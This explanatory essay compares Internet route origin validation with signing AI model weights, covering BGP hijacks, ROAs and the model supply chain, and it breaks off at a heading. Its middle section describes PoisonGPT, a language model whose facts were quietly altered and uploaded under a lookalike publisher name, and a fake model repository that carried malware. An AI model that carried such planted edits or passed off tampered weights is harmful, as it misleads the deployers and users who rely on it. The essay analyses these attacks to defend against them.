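# Internet route origin validation as a precedent for signed provenance of AI model weights

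## Why Internet routes and downloaded AI models are taken on trust

Route origin validation is a security check on Internet routing. The holder of a block of Internet addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce that block, and other networks compare the announcements they receive with the record. Model signing is a similar but newer practice. A developer attaches a digital signature to the files of an AI model it releases, so anyone who downloads them can confirm who published them and that nobody has altered them since. In both cases, engineers added signatures to a system that was already in worldwide use and whose participants mostly trusted what they received. Routing has had signatures for much longer, so its history is some evidence of how signing might go for models. The strength of that evidence depends on how similar the two systems are, starting with how each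 worked before signatures.

### How networks learn where to send traffic

The Internet consists of separately run networks, including those of telecoms companies, cloud providers and universities. Engineers call each one an autonomous system (AS), a group of routers under one administration that outsiders can treat as a single unit, and each has a number. *BGP in 2025* (2026), an annual survey by APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, counted about 77,900 of them in January 2026. About 66,500 are at the edge and carry no traffic for other networks, while the remaining 11,400 do.

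Networks hold addresses in blocks called prefixes. An address in IPv4, the older kind, is 32 bits long, and people write it as four numbers between 0 and 255. The notation 10.20.0.0/16 stands for every address whose first 16 bits match those of 10.20.0.0. The other 16 bits can vary, which gives 2^16 = 65,536 addresses. In general, a /n block contains 2^(32−n) addresses, so a /22 has 1,024 and a /24 has 256.

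Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which prefixes they can reach. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) specifies the current version. Suppose network A holds a prefix. A's router sends neighbouring networks a message with the prefix and a path, which at this point contains only A's number. If neighbour B adopts the route, B's router adds B's number to the front of the path and sends the message on to B's own neighbours, which see the path "B A". If C then adopts it, C's neighbours see "C B A". The last number on the path identifies the origin, the network that claims the prefix as its own. When a network has several routes to the same prefix, it chooses by its operator's preferences first, and if those are equal it normally takes the shorter path.

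Routers pass on only the routes they use, so a network that accepts a false route usually spreads it too. Nobody keeps a master copy of the routing table to check routes against. As APNIC points out, every network has a slightly different view of the table, which contained about 1,050,000 IPv4 prefixes by January 2026.

Prefixes can overlap. When several prefixes in a router's table contain a packet's destination address, the router forwards the packet along the route for the longest prefix, which covers the smallest block of addresses. Path length and operator preferences count only between routes to the same block. *Classless Inter-domain Routing (CIDR)* (Fuller and Li, 2006) explains a good use of this rule. A customer whose addresses lie inside its old provider's large block can keep them when it moves to a new provider, because the new provider announces the customer's small block and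 that announcement overrides the large one. More than half of the IPv4 prefixes in the 2026 table, about 544,000, lie inside larger blocks that the same network or another one also announces. An operator therefore cannot treat a more specific route as suspicious in itself.

A hijacker can exploit the same rule. In August 2006 Fuller and Li gave the example of a popular server whose provider announces a /20. Anyone who announces the /24 containing that server draws its traffic away from almost everywhere, because routers always prefer the smaller block. Fuller and Li proposed that providers filter the routes they accept from each other, but conceded that this was hard to arrange in such a decentralised system.

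Murphy (2006), in *BGP Security Vulnerabilities Analysis*, traced the problem to BGP's lack of any way to check that a network has the authority to announce a prefix. Two neighbours can protect the connection between them with a shared secret, which stops outsiders from injecting messages but doesn't stop a genuine neighbour from sending a false route or unknowingly repeating one.

### The YouTube outage of 24 February 2008

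Eighteen months after that warning, the government of Pakistan told Internet providers to block YouTube, and Pakistan Telecom did so by changing how its own network routed YouTube's addresses. Accounts differ on how it made the change. Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski (2008), of the monitoring company Renesys, thought that the company had simply set its routers to discard the traffic. According to *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008), a post written that day on a Columbia University site, the company had set up its own machines at YouTube's addresses. Either measure would have affected only Pakistan if the route had stayed inside the country.

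YouTube at the time announced 208.65.152.0/22, a block of 1,024 addresses. The 256 addresses of 208.65.153.0/24 lie inside it, and they included all three addresses behind youtube.com. YouTube did not announce that smaller block separately. RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, a reconstruction by the European address registry from its own route recordings, gives the sequence (times are UTC):

- At 18:47 Pakistan Telecom (AS 17557) announces 208.65.153.0/24 to the outside. Its upstream provider, PCCW Global (AS 3491), passes the route on. Within two minutes it has reached its widest spread, and routers around the world send YouTube's visitors to Pakistan.
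- At 20:07 YouTube (AS 36561) announces the same /24. The two routes now cover the same block, so the ordinary tie-breaks such as path length decide between them, and Pakistan Telecom keeps part of the traffic.
- At 20:18 YouTube splits the /24 and announces both halves as /25s. Every router that receives these sends the traffic to YouTube.
- At 20:51 Pakistan Telecom's number starts to appear one extra time in the path of its routes. The longer path moves more routers over to YouTube's /24.
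- At 21:01 PCCW withdraws the routes that Pakistan Telecom originated, and the hijack ends.

YouTube defended itself by announcing smaller address blocks than the intruder's, but this defence has a limit. The /25s reached only 21 of the networks that feed RIPE NCC's recordings, against 105 for the /24. Many providers refuse very small blocks, partly as a defence against hijacks, so the victim soon runs out of smaller blocks to announce. The incident ended because of a decision by one company, PCCW, which sat between the culprit and everyone else. CircleID also blamed PCCW, which had not checked its customer's announcement and on which the networks beyond relied. RIPE NCC cautions that its recordings cannot show how many sites lost their connection to YouTube.

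Every router involved followed the protocol correctly. The false route listed Pakistan Telecom's own number as its origin, but no network had an authoritative record to check it against. The registry reported that its members were discussing digital certificates for address holdings. Those certificates became the basis of the route origin authorisation, a signed record of which network may originate a prefix.

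### How a model gets from its developer to the people who run it

A trained AI model is a set of files of numbers called weights. Training a model is expensive and copying its weights is cheap, so many developers publish their weights for others to use. Google described the usual process in an April 2025 post introducing a model-signing library. One organisation trains a large general model, a second team, often at another company, fine-tunes it (trains it further on data for a particular task), and somebody then builds the result into an application. Between these stages, the files sit on model hubs, which are websites such as Hugging Face and Kaggle where anyone can download them.

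People who run models on their own machines often get the weights through an additional party, the quantiser, which converts them to a coarser number format, such as four bits per weight, so that the model takes up less memory. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that the quantiser is usually neither the original developer nor the user. The 198 popular repositories of quantised models they examined came from 61 publishers. The person or organisation that runs the model is called the deployer.

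Fine-tuned and quantised versions are both derived models under the working definition in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which covers any model that takes another's weights and then trains, quantises or merges them, but not one that reuses only the architecture or code. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, where a single IBM language model has 146 derivatives. Of the 109,211 models in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), about 90 per cent descend from just 161 base models. Most of the chains are only a generation or two long, so the typical derived model is close to a well-known ancestor, but its user still depends on whoever made each step in between.

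A deployer who downloads a model sees a publisher's name, a description, some download figures and the files. Reading the weights doesn't help, because nobody can tell from billions of numbers how the model will behave. Huynh and Hardouin, of the French company Mithril Security, demonstrated the problem in *PoisonGPT* (2023). They edited GPT-J-6B, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, using ROME, an algorithm that changes one fact in a model while leaving the rest of its behaviour nearly untouched. The edited model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h".

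On ToxiGen, a test of how well a model recognises toxic language, the altered model's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. Huynh and Hardouin concluded that benchmarks would hardly ever catch such an edit. The result is weak evidence for that, because a toxicity test is unlikely to detect a wrong answer about the moon landing. Still, a tester who does not know which fact somebody has changed has to guess what to ask. Mithril Security was then building a product to prove where models come from, so it had a commercial interest in their argument.

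In both PoisonGPT and the YouTube hijack, a stranger put a false item into a distribution system while claiming someone else's identity, and nothing in the item itself revealed that it was false. The false route spread on its own because routers everywhere picked it by rule, whereas the false model depended on a person mistyping or misreading a name. Hugging Face let only EleutherAI's administrators upload under the group's real name, which is why Huynh and Hardouin needed a misspelling. BGP had no such restriction, so Pakistan Telecom could claim YouTube's actual addresses. But a hijack that cuts off a large website is easy to notice, and YouTube responded within about 80 minutes. A model with one altered fact keeps working, and its users may never notice. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Huynh and Hardouin went public, but disabling a repository does not affect copies that people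 have already downloaded.

That demonstration had no reported victims. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, 2026) describes a criminal use of the same lookalike trick, which the security company found on 7 May 2026. The attackers had uploaded a copy of an OpenAI model that strips personal information from text, with a description taken almost word for word from OpenAI's. According to The Hacker News (2026), the fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated that figure. A script in the repository installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The case is good evidence that a model under a false name can spread widely on a hub, but it doesn't show that anyone has yet attacked users through the weights themselves.

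### What a hash, a signature and a chain of certificates establish

Three cryptographic tools recur in both systems, each built on the one before.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. If a deployer hashes a downloaded file and gets the same result as the developer, the two files are identical. This check is only as reliable as the deployer's source for the developer's hash, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash posted next to it.

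A digital signature deals with that weakness. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key for everyone else. The signer computes a signature from the private key and the hash of a file, and anyone with the public key can test whether the signature, hash and key match. If they do, somebody who held the private key signed exactly this content. For a model with many files, the format described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists the hash of each file and puts one signature over the whole list. The test cannot establish whether the signed content is true or good. Liu and Tsai give the example of a quantiser who plants a backdoor in a model and then signs it. The valid signature proves that the file came from that quantiser, but not that it is a faithful conversion of the developer's weights.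 Huynh and Hardouin could also have validly signed PoisonGPT with their own key, but not with EleutherAI's.

The checker also needs to know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement by another party that a public key belongs to a given holder. A further certificate can vouch for that party's key, and so on up to a trust anchor, a key that the checker simply decides to trust. *Are We There Yet?* (Gilad, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from routing. The trust anchor is the key of RIPE, the European registry. RIPE certifies that a certain key belongs to the holder of 91.0.0.0/10, Deutsche Telekom, which uses that key to sign a record naming the network entitled to announce the block. A router operator in Brazil who has never dealt with Deutsche Telekom can check both steps with only RIPE's public key. The operator still has to trust RIPE, which knows who holds which addresses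 because it handed them out, and trust Deutsche Telekom to write the record correctly.

Signed statements protect nobody until someone checks them. Google argued that signatures would prevent most tampering with models if users verified them on upload, before deployment and before any further training, and if the training systems themselves were sound. Those conditions describe a finished system. While adoption is under way, most items have no signed statement, and a recipient who refused them all would lose much of the Internet, or most of the models on a hub. So recipients accept unsigned items, and many do not check the signed ones either. An attacker can look for victims who have signed nothing and recipients who verify nothing. How much do signed statements protect anyone while the system still passes along unsigned items?

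## How address holders authorise a network and how routers check it

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) supplies the authoritative record that networks lacked when Pakistan Telecom announced YouTube's addresses. *An Infrastructure to Support Secure Internet Routing* (Lepinski and Kent, 2012) describes its three parts: certificates that tie blocks of addresses to their holders, signed statements in which holders authorise a network to announce those addresses, and repositories from which anyone can download both. *BGP Prefix Origin Validation* (Mohapatra, Scudder and colleagues, 2013) defines how a router compares the routes it receives with those statements.

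### From a registry to a signed authorisation

RPKI certificates follow the hierarchy through which Internet addresses were allocated long before RPKI existed. IANA, which coordinates Internet numbers worldwide, gives large blocks to five regional registries: AFRINIC, APNIC, ARIN, LACNIC and RIPE NCC. The registries give smaller blocks to Internet providers and other organisations, sometimes through a national registry, and a provider may pass part of its block to a customer. Whoever allocated a block issues the certificate for it. Deutsche Telekom, for example, has its certificate from RIPE NCC and would itself certify a customer to which it passed some of its addresses. In most other certificate systems, an applicant can go to any issuer.

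Lepinski and Kent deliberately kept the holder's identity out of the certificates. The issuer fills the name field with something that means nothing to outsiders, such as an internal customer number. A certificate establishes only that the owner of a particular private key may make statements about particular addresses. If registries had vouched for names too, they would have had to check each member's right to its name and be liable for mistakes. Leaving names out made it easier for registries to take on issuing certificates.

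Each network that checks routes chooses its own trust anchors. In *Origin Validation Operation Based on the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)*, a guide for operators, Bush (2014) assumed that a single worldwide root would eventually be necessary. In *The Fault in Our Drafts*, Jacobsen, Kirsch and colleagues (2026) still describe the regional registries as the roots.

A holder with a certificate can sign a route origin authorisation (ROA). Snijders (2024), in *A Profile for Route Origin Authorizations (ROAs)*, sets out the current format, which has these fields:

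- one AS number, for the network that may originate the routes
- one or more prefixes that this network may announce
- for each prefix, an optional maximum length, which is the smallest block inside the prefix that the network may announce separately.

If a ROA lists the prefix 203.0.113.0/24 with a maximum length of 26, the network it authorises may announce the whole /24, either of its /25 halves or any of its four /26 quarters, but no /27. Without a maximum length, the network may announce only the exact prefix. A holder who wants two networks to originate the same prefix signs two ROAs.

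The holder signs each ROA with a new private key instead of its long-term key. It issues a certificate for the matching public key and can destroy the private key after signing. To withdraw the ROA, the holder revokes that certificate. The ROA also expires with the certificate, so the holder, or the registry on its behalf, has to keep renewing it.

### From the repository to the router

The signed ROA then goes into a repository. Many holders let their registry do the signing and publishing, which is called hosted RPKI. Others run their own signing software under a certificate from the registry (delegated RPKI) and may also run their own repository. In December 2025, Müller-Brus, Bruder and colleagues counted 100 repositories (*A first look at common RPKI publication practices*, 2025). The five regional registries' own servers distributed 91 per cent of the authorisations.

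Nobody has to trust the repository itself. If its operator or an intruder alters a ROA, the signature check fails. Deleting a ROA or restoring an outdated one would not break any signature, so each issuer also signs a manifest that lists all its current files with a hash of each. Comparing the repository's files with this list reveals any that are missing or outdated. The manifest also has a serial number and a date by which the next one is due.

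Networks that want to check routes run a program called a validator, which works through the repositories every few minutes:

1. It starts at the trust anchors and downloads the certificates, ROAs, manifests and revocation lists, following links from each certificate to the place where its holder publishes.
2. It checks the signature and date of every manifest and compares the files with the hashes in it.
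3. It follows each certificate back to a trust anchor and looks for it in the revocation lists.
4. It checks the signature on each ROA and confirms that every prefix in the ROA lies within the addresses on the certificate. If one prefix doesn't, the validator discards the whole ROA.
5. It reduces each surviving ROA to one or more triples, each consisting of a prefix, a maximum length and an AS number.

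Jacobsen and colleagues put the total at more than 400,000 objects in May 2026. Routinator accounts for 72 per cent of validator installations, rpki-client for 21 per cent and FORT for 5 per cent. The validator produces an unsigned table of triples, which the network's routers collect through a small protocol made for the purpose.

Repositories and validators update at different times, so two networks can hold slightly different tables and briefly disagree about the same route. Mohapatra and colleagues accept this as unavoidable when many parties keep copies of data that others publish.

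### The rule for valid, invalid and not found

The rule of Mohapatra and colleagues compares a triple containing prefix P of length p, maximum length m and AS number A with a route to prefix Q of length q whose path ends in AS number O.

- The triple *covers* the route if p ≤ q and the first p bits of P and Q are identical. In other words, Q is either P itself or a smaller block inside P.
- The triple *matches* the route if it covers the route, q ≤ m, and O = A.

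The router then gives the route one of three results:

- *Not found*: no triple covers the route.
- *Valid*: at least one triple matches the route.
- *Invalid*: at least one triple covers the route, but none matches it.

Suppose the holder of 10.20.0.0/16 has signed one ROA, for AS 64500 with a maximum length of 16, and AS 64666 is an intruder. The validator turns the ROA into the triple (10.20.0.0/16, 16, AS 64500). A router that has only this triple classifies routes as follows.

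| Route | Origin | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.20.0.0/16 | AS 64500 | valid | covered, length 16 allowed, right origin |
| 10.20.0.0/16 | AS 64666 | invalid | covered, wrong origin |
| 10.20.5.0/24 | AS 64500 | invalid | covered, right origin, but 24 is more than 16 |
| 10.20.5.0/24 | AS 64666 | invalid | covered, wrong origin and too long |
| 10.30.0.0/16 | any | not found | no triple covers it |
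| 10.20.0.0/15 | AS 64666 | not found | larger than the ROA's prefix, so not covered |

The /24 from AS 64500 is invalid even though the holder's own network announced it. If the holder wants to announce that block separately, Bush advises adding a ROA for exactly that /24, because a generous maximum length helps attackers who forge the origin, which is a weakness of the whole scheme. The /15 in the last row contains the holder's /16 and the neighbouring /16, and no ROA covers the combined block. The intruder gains little from announcing it where routers also have the holder's /16, because they prefer the smaller block.

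A route is valid if it matches any one triple, so a new ROA can never make a valid route invalid, but it can make a not-found route invalid. Suppose a customer announces a /24 from its own network, the /24 lies inside its provider's /16, and no ROA covers it yet. If the provider signs a ROA for the /16, the customer's route becomes invalid as soon as validators pick up the ROA. Bush therefore tells providers to make sure that their customers' blocks have correct ROAs before signing a ROA for the larger block. Removing a ROA can also make routes invalid. If a prefix has ROAs for two networks and one expires, the other still covers the prefix, so the routes of the network that lost its ROA become invalid.

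The rule would have worked on the YouTube hijack. If YouTube had signed a ROA for its /22 with a maximum length of 22, Pakistan Telecom's /24 would have been invalid, but so would YouTube's own emergency /24 and /25s, which were also too long. This would have done no harm in a network that dropped invalid routes, because without the smaller blocks, packets would have followed the /22 to YouTube. Bush writes that validation removes the need for such defensive announcements, but that holds only in networks that check. Other networks would still have needed YouTube's smaller blocks, and any checking network in between would have refused to pass them on.

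### Cryptography outside the router, and unchanged BGP messages

In this system, a router only looks up a prefix in a table and compares two numbers, and it handles no signatures. Bush explains that designers wanted origin validation to run on existing routers without significant hardware upgrades, and that checking certificates would have given them a lot of extra work. Gilad and colleagues add that routers could already filter routes long before RPKI, so RPKI mostly gives them a new source for their filters.

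The drawback is that a router cannot check the triples it receives from its validator, so anyone who controls the validator, or the connection to it, can decide which routes pass. Operators therefore place validators close to their routers, and Bush recommends connecting each router to more than one validator. Doering (2026), an operator who runs two different validators on two virtual machines, reports that they need very little maintenance.

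The signed records travel through separate repositories, so BGP messages do not change. A network can therefore start validating even if its neighbours do not use RPKI, and a holder can sign without asking any network on the path to change anything. Neither would be possible if every router between the holder and the validating network had to pass on the signatures. Each network also validates routes for itself, and Bush advises operators not to accept a neighbour's result, since the neighbour may use other trust anchors or older data.

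But the AS number at the end of the path is unsigned, so an intruder can write the authorised number there. Mohapatra and colleagues therefore describe their method more as protection against misconfiguration than as security in the strong sense.

### Why operators drop invalid routes instead of ranking them lower

Mohapatra and colleagues forbid router software to exclude a route because of its validation result unless the operator has configured it to do so. Some manufacturers got this wrong, and Bush (2018), in *Clarifications to BGP Origin Validation Based on Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)*, repeated that every route should get a result but that software must not apply a policy based on that result unless the operator tells it to.

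A cautious operator might then keep invalid routes but give them the lowest preference, so that routers use them only when they have no other route to the same block. If the record is wrong, nobody loses a connection. This works against an intruder who announces exactly the same block as the holder. In the example above, a router that has the /16 from both AS 64500 and AS 64666 would pick the valid route.

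Giving invalid routes a low preference fails when AS 64666 announces 10.20.5.0/24. Nobody else announces that /24, so the router still selects the invalid route, and because routers follow the longest matching prefix, it sends every packet for those 256 addresses to AS 64666. If the router had dropped the route, the packets would have followed the /16 to the right network. Ranking therefore doesn't protect against subprefix hijacks, which are the more damaging kind, as YouTube's case showed.

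Snijders (2021), in *What are best practices for RPKI ROV in transit networks*, raised another objection on the mailing list of NANOG, the North American Network Operators' Group. If preference depends on the validation result, each new ROA changes the preference of existing routes, and routers send a wave of updates about routes that have not otherwise changed. The same objection applies to ranking valid routes above not-found ones, which Bush had recommended in 2014. NLNOG's *Rejecting RPKI Invalid BGP Routes*, a guide to filter configuration, now calls such ranking harmful and tells operators to reject invalid routes outright.

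Ranking was nevertheless more common than enforcement at first. Gilad and colleagues surveyed more than 100 practitioners for their 2017 paper. Over 10 per cent lowered the preference of invalid routes, and fewer than 6 per cent enforced the check. The respondents came from specialist mailing lists, so operators in general were probably doing less of either.

Some providers that drop invalid routes make exceptions for their own customers. Herdes (2026), an engineer at Cloudflare, quotes a February 2026 message from James Bensley, a network operator, about a customer that has a ROA for a /22 and connects to his network in two places. The customer announces a different /24 at each place to steer its incoming traffic. Both routes are invalid, but the provider accepts them if they appear on a separate list of the customer's prefixes and carry a mark that stops them from travelling further. Herdes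 called this a slippery slope, because a large network that lets in a hijacked small block does serious damage, and said that the customer should sign ROAs for the /24s. This takes the customer a little work and removes the need for an exception, but it also authorises announcing the /24s to the whole Internet, which this customer never intended. Herdes conceded that a ROA cannot express that limit.

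### Why networks accept routes that no ROA covers

Origin validation fails open. When no triple covers a route, the result is "not found" and the network treats the route as it would have before RPKI. Router software gives the same result to routes it has not checked. In 2014 Bush expected coverage to be incomplete for a long time and told operators to keep using not-found routes. This made gradual adoption possible, but no network's check protects an address holder without a ROA.

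In February 2026, subscribers to the NANOG list discussed whether operators will ever be able to drop these routes. Saku Ytti wanted to get rid of prefix lists, the per-customer lists of acceptable prefixes that providers load into their routers. Operators generate these lists from routing registries, databases in which networks describe their own routes, and Ytti's had grown so large that he had trouble loading new configurations. He proposed checking customers' routes against RPKI, using registry data in a local override file to fill in the missing authorisations (which he put at 20 to 25 per cent), and dropping every route that was not valid.

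Snijders (2026), in *How long AS-PATH policies have you used*, advised strongly against accepting only valid routes. He wrote that operators large and small reject invalid routes and nothing else, and that "the fail-safe is to fail open". A signed record that contradicts a route is good enough evidence to reject it automatically, whereas a missing record may only mean that the validator has crashed. He had found several bugs that would let an outsider break the connection between validator and router. A network that accepts not-found routes would then lose the protection but keep its traffic flowing. *RPKI* (Schulmann, Vogel and Waidner, 2024) describes the same fallback, in which routers eventually return to ordinary BGP if the validator stays unavailable. A network that accepts only valid routes would lose its routes.

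Bensley also thought dropping not-found routes was years away, but for a different reason. He estimated that it would need ROAs for more than 95 per cent of prefixes; the share at the end of 2025 was just under 60 per cent. Even at 95 per cent, a network that dropped the rest would lose about 50,000 of the 1,050,000 IPv4 prefixes in the table.

Snijders (2023), in *Acceptance of RPKI unknown in ROV*, argued that networks could never safely drop not-found routes, however few there were. He was replying to an operator with 206,700 such routes in use, and asked readers to imagine North American destinations being unreachable for 23 hours because a signing fault at the registry had made all its ROAs disappear. For routes from the Internet at large, this is a stronger argument against dropping not-found routes than incomplete coverage, because it would still apply once nearly everyone had signed.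 If the ROAs disappeared while networks still accepted not-found routes, a holder would be exposed only if somebody attacked or made a mistake during the gap, but strict filtering would cut off every holder in the region at once.

Failing open also has drawbacks. Bensley reported that spammers sometimes try to announce unused address space that nobody has signed for. Origin validation classes those routes as "not found" and lets them in, so his network blocks them with prefix lists. Schulmann and colleagues are more critical of current practice, which they call a "fail-open test mode". They worry that nobody knows how the system would perform if networks depended on it, and recommend that networks gain experience with strict validation and move to it. Snijders would presumably share that worry, but concludes that networks should keep failing open.

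Ytti (2026) later defended a compromise in the same discussion: providers could load registry data into the routers' tables only for prefixes without a ROA. Routers would then check the origin of those routes too, which ordinary prefix lists do not do. He granted that the registry data was insecure, but prefix lists already rely on it. Snijders had asked what anyone could put into the override file without diluting the purpose of RPKI, and Ytti thought such objections emotional. His proposal would give a provider a better check on its own customers, but it would also mix signed and unsigned statements in one table, and routers could no longer tell them apart.

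At least one network already drops not-found routes from its downstream customers, its operator said on a RIPE mailing list in July 2026. Dropping these routes is more practical for customers than for the rest of the Internet, because a provider has a contract with its customers and can ask them to sign, and a mistake affects only their routes. But the network then depends on its validators to keep those customers connected. Doering replied that this was all the more reason for the network to run its own validators instead of relying on a free public service.

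## Attacks that pass origin validation, and attempts to check the whole path

Origin validation checks the last AS number on a route's path, but that number is unsigned. ROAs are public, so an attacker can look up which number to put there.

### Forging the origin

In the earlier example, the holder of 10.20.0.0/16 authorised AS 64500, so the route was invalid when AS 64666 announced the block under its own number. If AS 64666 instead announces the block with the path "64666 64500", posing as a neighbour of AS 64500 that passes on a genuine route, the origin matches the ROA and the route is valid. The amount of traffic the intruder gains depends on the block it announces and on the ROA's maximum length.

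| AS 64666 announces | Path | ROA with maximum length 16 | ROA with maximum length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.20.0.0/16 | 64666 | invalid | invalid |
| 10.20.0.0/16 | 64666 64500 | valid, competes with the real /16 | valid, competes with the real /16 |
| 10.20.5.0/24 | 64666 | invalid | invalid |
| 10.20.5.0/24 | 64666 64500 | invalid | valid, and no rival route |

A forged /16 competes with the genuine one, and the extra number makes its path longer. Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, calculated the effect on a 2012 map of 39,056 networks, assuming every network checked origins. On average, at least 60 per cent of networks still chose the genuine route, so origin validation gives some protection even against an attack it cannot detect.

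If AS 64500 announces only the /16, no legitimate /24 competes with the forged one, so the intruder gets all the traffic for those 256 addresses from every network the forged route reaches. This is as bad as the plain subprefix hijack that ROAs were meant to stop.

### ROAs that permit too much

Gilad and colleagues call a ROA loose if it permits smaller blocks that the holder does not announce. In data from July 2016, almost 30 per cent of the announced prefixes that had a ROA were exposed by loose ROAs. Over 85 per cent of the loose ROAs allowed blocks down to /24, or /48 in IPv6, which are the smallest that most networks accept. Swisscom, for instance, had a ROA for 81.62.0.0/15 with a maximum length of 24, but announced only the /15 and its two halves. Some administrators misunderstood the maximum length field, and others thought a high value would save them from editing the ROA later.

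Gilad, Sagga and Goldberg (2017), in *MaxLength Considered Harmful to the RPKI*, counted ROA entries instead of announced prefixes. In June 2017 about 12 per cent of entries had a maximum length longer than the prefix, and 84 per cent of those, or about one entry in ten overall, were loose. ROAs covered less than a tenth of announced prefixes at the time of both counts, so neither count is a good guide to the share of loose ROAs today.

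The remedy is a minimal ROA, which lists exactly the blocks that the holder announces. *The Use of maxLength in the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI)* (Gilad, Goldberg and colleagues, 2022) made this official best practice and advised holders to avoid the maximum-length field except in specific cases. The holder then has to update the ROA before announcing a new block and wait for the change to reach other networks. Routers also have more entries to store. According to the 2017 count, minimal ROAs would add 13,000 entries to a list of 40,000. Once every prefix had a ROA, however, the maximum-length field could shorten the list by an estimated 6.2 per cent at most.

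### Two hijacks that routers classified as valid

*What can be learned from recent BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* (Madory, 2022) reconstructs an attack on 17 August 2022 against Celer Bridge, a cryptocurrency conversion service that ran partly on Amazon's servers. The attacker first added false records to AltDB, a free routing registry, so that providers' prefix lists would let a forged route through. At 19:39 UTC a route to 44.235.216.0/24 appeared through QuickhostUK, a small hosting company, with one of Amazon's AS numbers at the end of the path. Amazon's ROA let three of its networks announce blocks of any size from a /10 to a /24, so the route passed origin validation. Amazon did not announce that /24 itself, so there was no competing route to the same block.

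The attacker then impersonated part of Celer's service and gave Celer's users contracts that sent their money to the attacker's wallet. The thefts took place between 19:51 and 21:49 and came to about $235,000. Amazon announced the same /24 at 23:07, an hour after the last forged route disappeared. Madory, an analyst at the network-monitoring company Kentik, argued that a ROA for Amazon's 44.224.0.0/11 alone, with a maximum length of 11, would have made the /24 invalid. The attacker's upstream provider, Arelion, rejects invalid routes. The attacker could still have forged a route for the /11, but it would have had to compete with Amazon's own route.

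Amazon now signs ROAs that match its routes exactly, but other large holders were slower to change. *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* (Madory, 2026) describes an attack on Softaculous, whose update servers were in 162.55.0.0/16, a block held by the German hosting company Hetzner. Hetzner's ROA allowed announcements of blocks as small as /24. On 28 August 2026 at 20:57 UTC, a route for 162.55.80.0/24 appeared with a path ending "62390 24940", the network numbers of the Romanian company NexonHost and of Hetzner. Nobody has established whether NexonHost, one of its customers or an intruder sent it.

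The forged route spread so widely that the attacker also passed a second check. Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites, confirms an applicant's control of a domain by connecting to it from several places. Enough of those connections reached the attacker's server that the attacker had a valid certificate 33 minutes after the hijack began, according to Ipregistry's *A 33-Hour BGP Hijack Passed RPKI, Fooled Let's Encrypt, and Shipped Malware* (2026). After about 12 hours, Hetzner announced the /24 itself and traffic returned to normal, but Hetzner withdrew the route that afternoon. The attacker resumed the hijack five and a half hours later and continued for another ten hours.

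Virtualizor's *Security Incident* (2026), the victim's own account, estimates that about 72 per cent of the networks that feed RIPE NCC's recordings followed the forged route while it was active. A small number of servers installed a malicious update, which the update software could not distinguish from a real one because it did not check a signature on the package. If the software had checked signatures against the vendor's public key, an attacker could have used a false route to delay an update but not to replace it. This supports signing files, including model weights, regardless of how secure the network that delivers them is.

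By 3 September Hetzner had cut the maximum length in its ROA to 16. Herdes (2026) wrote that this setting would have made the hijack much less effective, because the attacker would have had to win on path length and operators' preferences. Madory agrees, and thinks it would also have stopped the certificate from being issued, but he warns against expecting origin validation to do much against a determined attacker.

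An attacker can also obtain the right AS number by fraud. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* (2026) describes a July 2025 case in which somebody used forged identity documents to buy a connection from a multinational provider under another organisation's AS number. The provider did not check who the customer was, and loose ROAs made the damage worse.

### Route leaks

A route can also cause harm when every number on its path is genuine. A customer network pays a provider to carry its traffic, while two peers carry traffic for each other's customers free of charge. A network normally announces its customers' routes to everyone, but announces routes from a peer or provider only to its own customers, because otherwise it would carry other networks' traffic without being paid. Schulmann and colleagues define a route leak as a path that breaks these rules.

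Suppose AS 64502 is the provider of AS 64500, and a small company, AS 64501, buys connections from both AS 64502 and AS 64503. AS 64501 learns the route to 10.20.0.0/16 from AS 64502 and, through a configuration mistake, passes it on to AS 64503. The path is now "64501 64502 64500". The origin is correct and the route is valid. AS 64503 prefers routes through paying customers, so it may start to send its traffic for the /16 through the small company. Such a leak can overload the company's lines or let the company read traffic that it would not otherwise see.

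The simplest remedy is the Only-to-Customer attribute, which RFC 9234 added to BGP in 2022. When a router sends a route to a customer or a peer, it attaches a mark with its own AS number, and the route may then be passed on only to customers. In the example, AS 64502 marks the route before sending it to AS 64501, whose router should then refuse to send it up to AS 64503. If it sends the route anyway, AS 64503 rejects it because a marked route should not come from a customer. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026) cites an estimate by Antonio Prado, on RIPE's research site, that wide use of the attribute could stop over 98 per cent of leaks that cross several networks. The mark is unsigned, however, so a network that leaks routes on purpose can remove it.

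### BGPsec: a signature at every step

BGPsec, a standard since 2017, protects the path with signatures. Each network adds a signature covering the announcement and the number of the neighbour it is sending it to. The receiver checks the whole chain with keys certified through RPKI. AS 64666 could not announce "64666 64500", because it would need a signature in which AS 64500 names AS 64666 as the recipient. A route leak would still pass, since every network on the leaked path did send the route.

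Routers have to make and check these signatures themselves as announcements arrive, which origin validation does not require. BGPsec also works only if every network on the path has adopted it. If one has not, the route continues as ordinary BGP, without signatures. Networks that use BGPsec must therefore keep accepting unsigned routes or lose contact with much of the Internet. In 2022 a subscriber to the NANOG list pointed out that an attacker can therefore send the forged path without BGPsec, and that only a network that rejects all unsigned routes is safe.

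### Where operators would rank security

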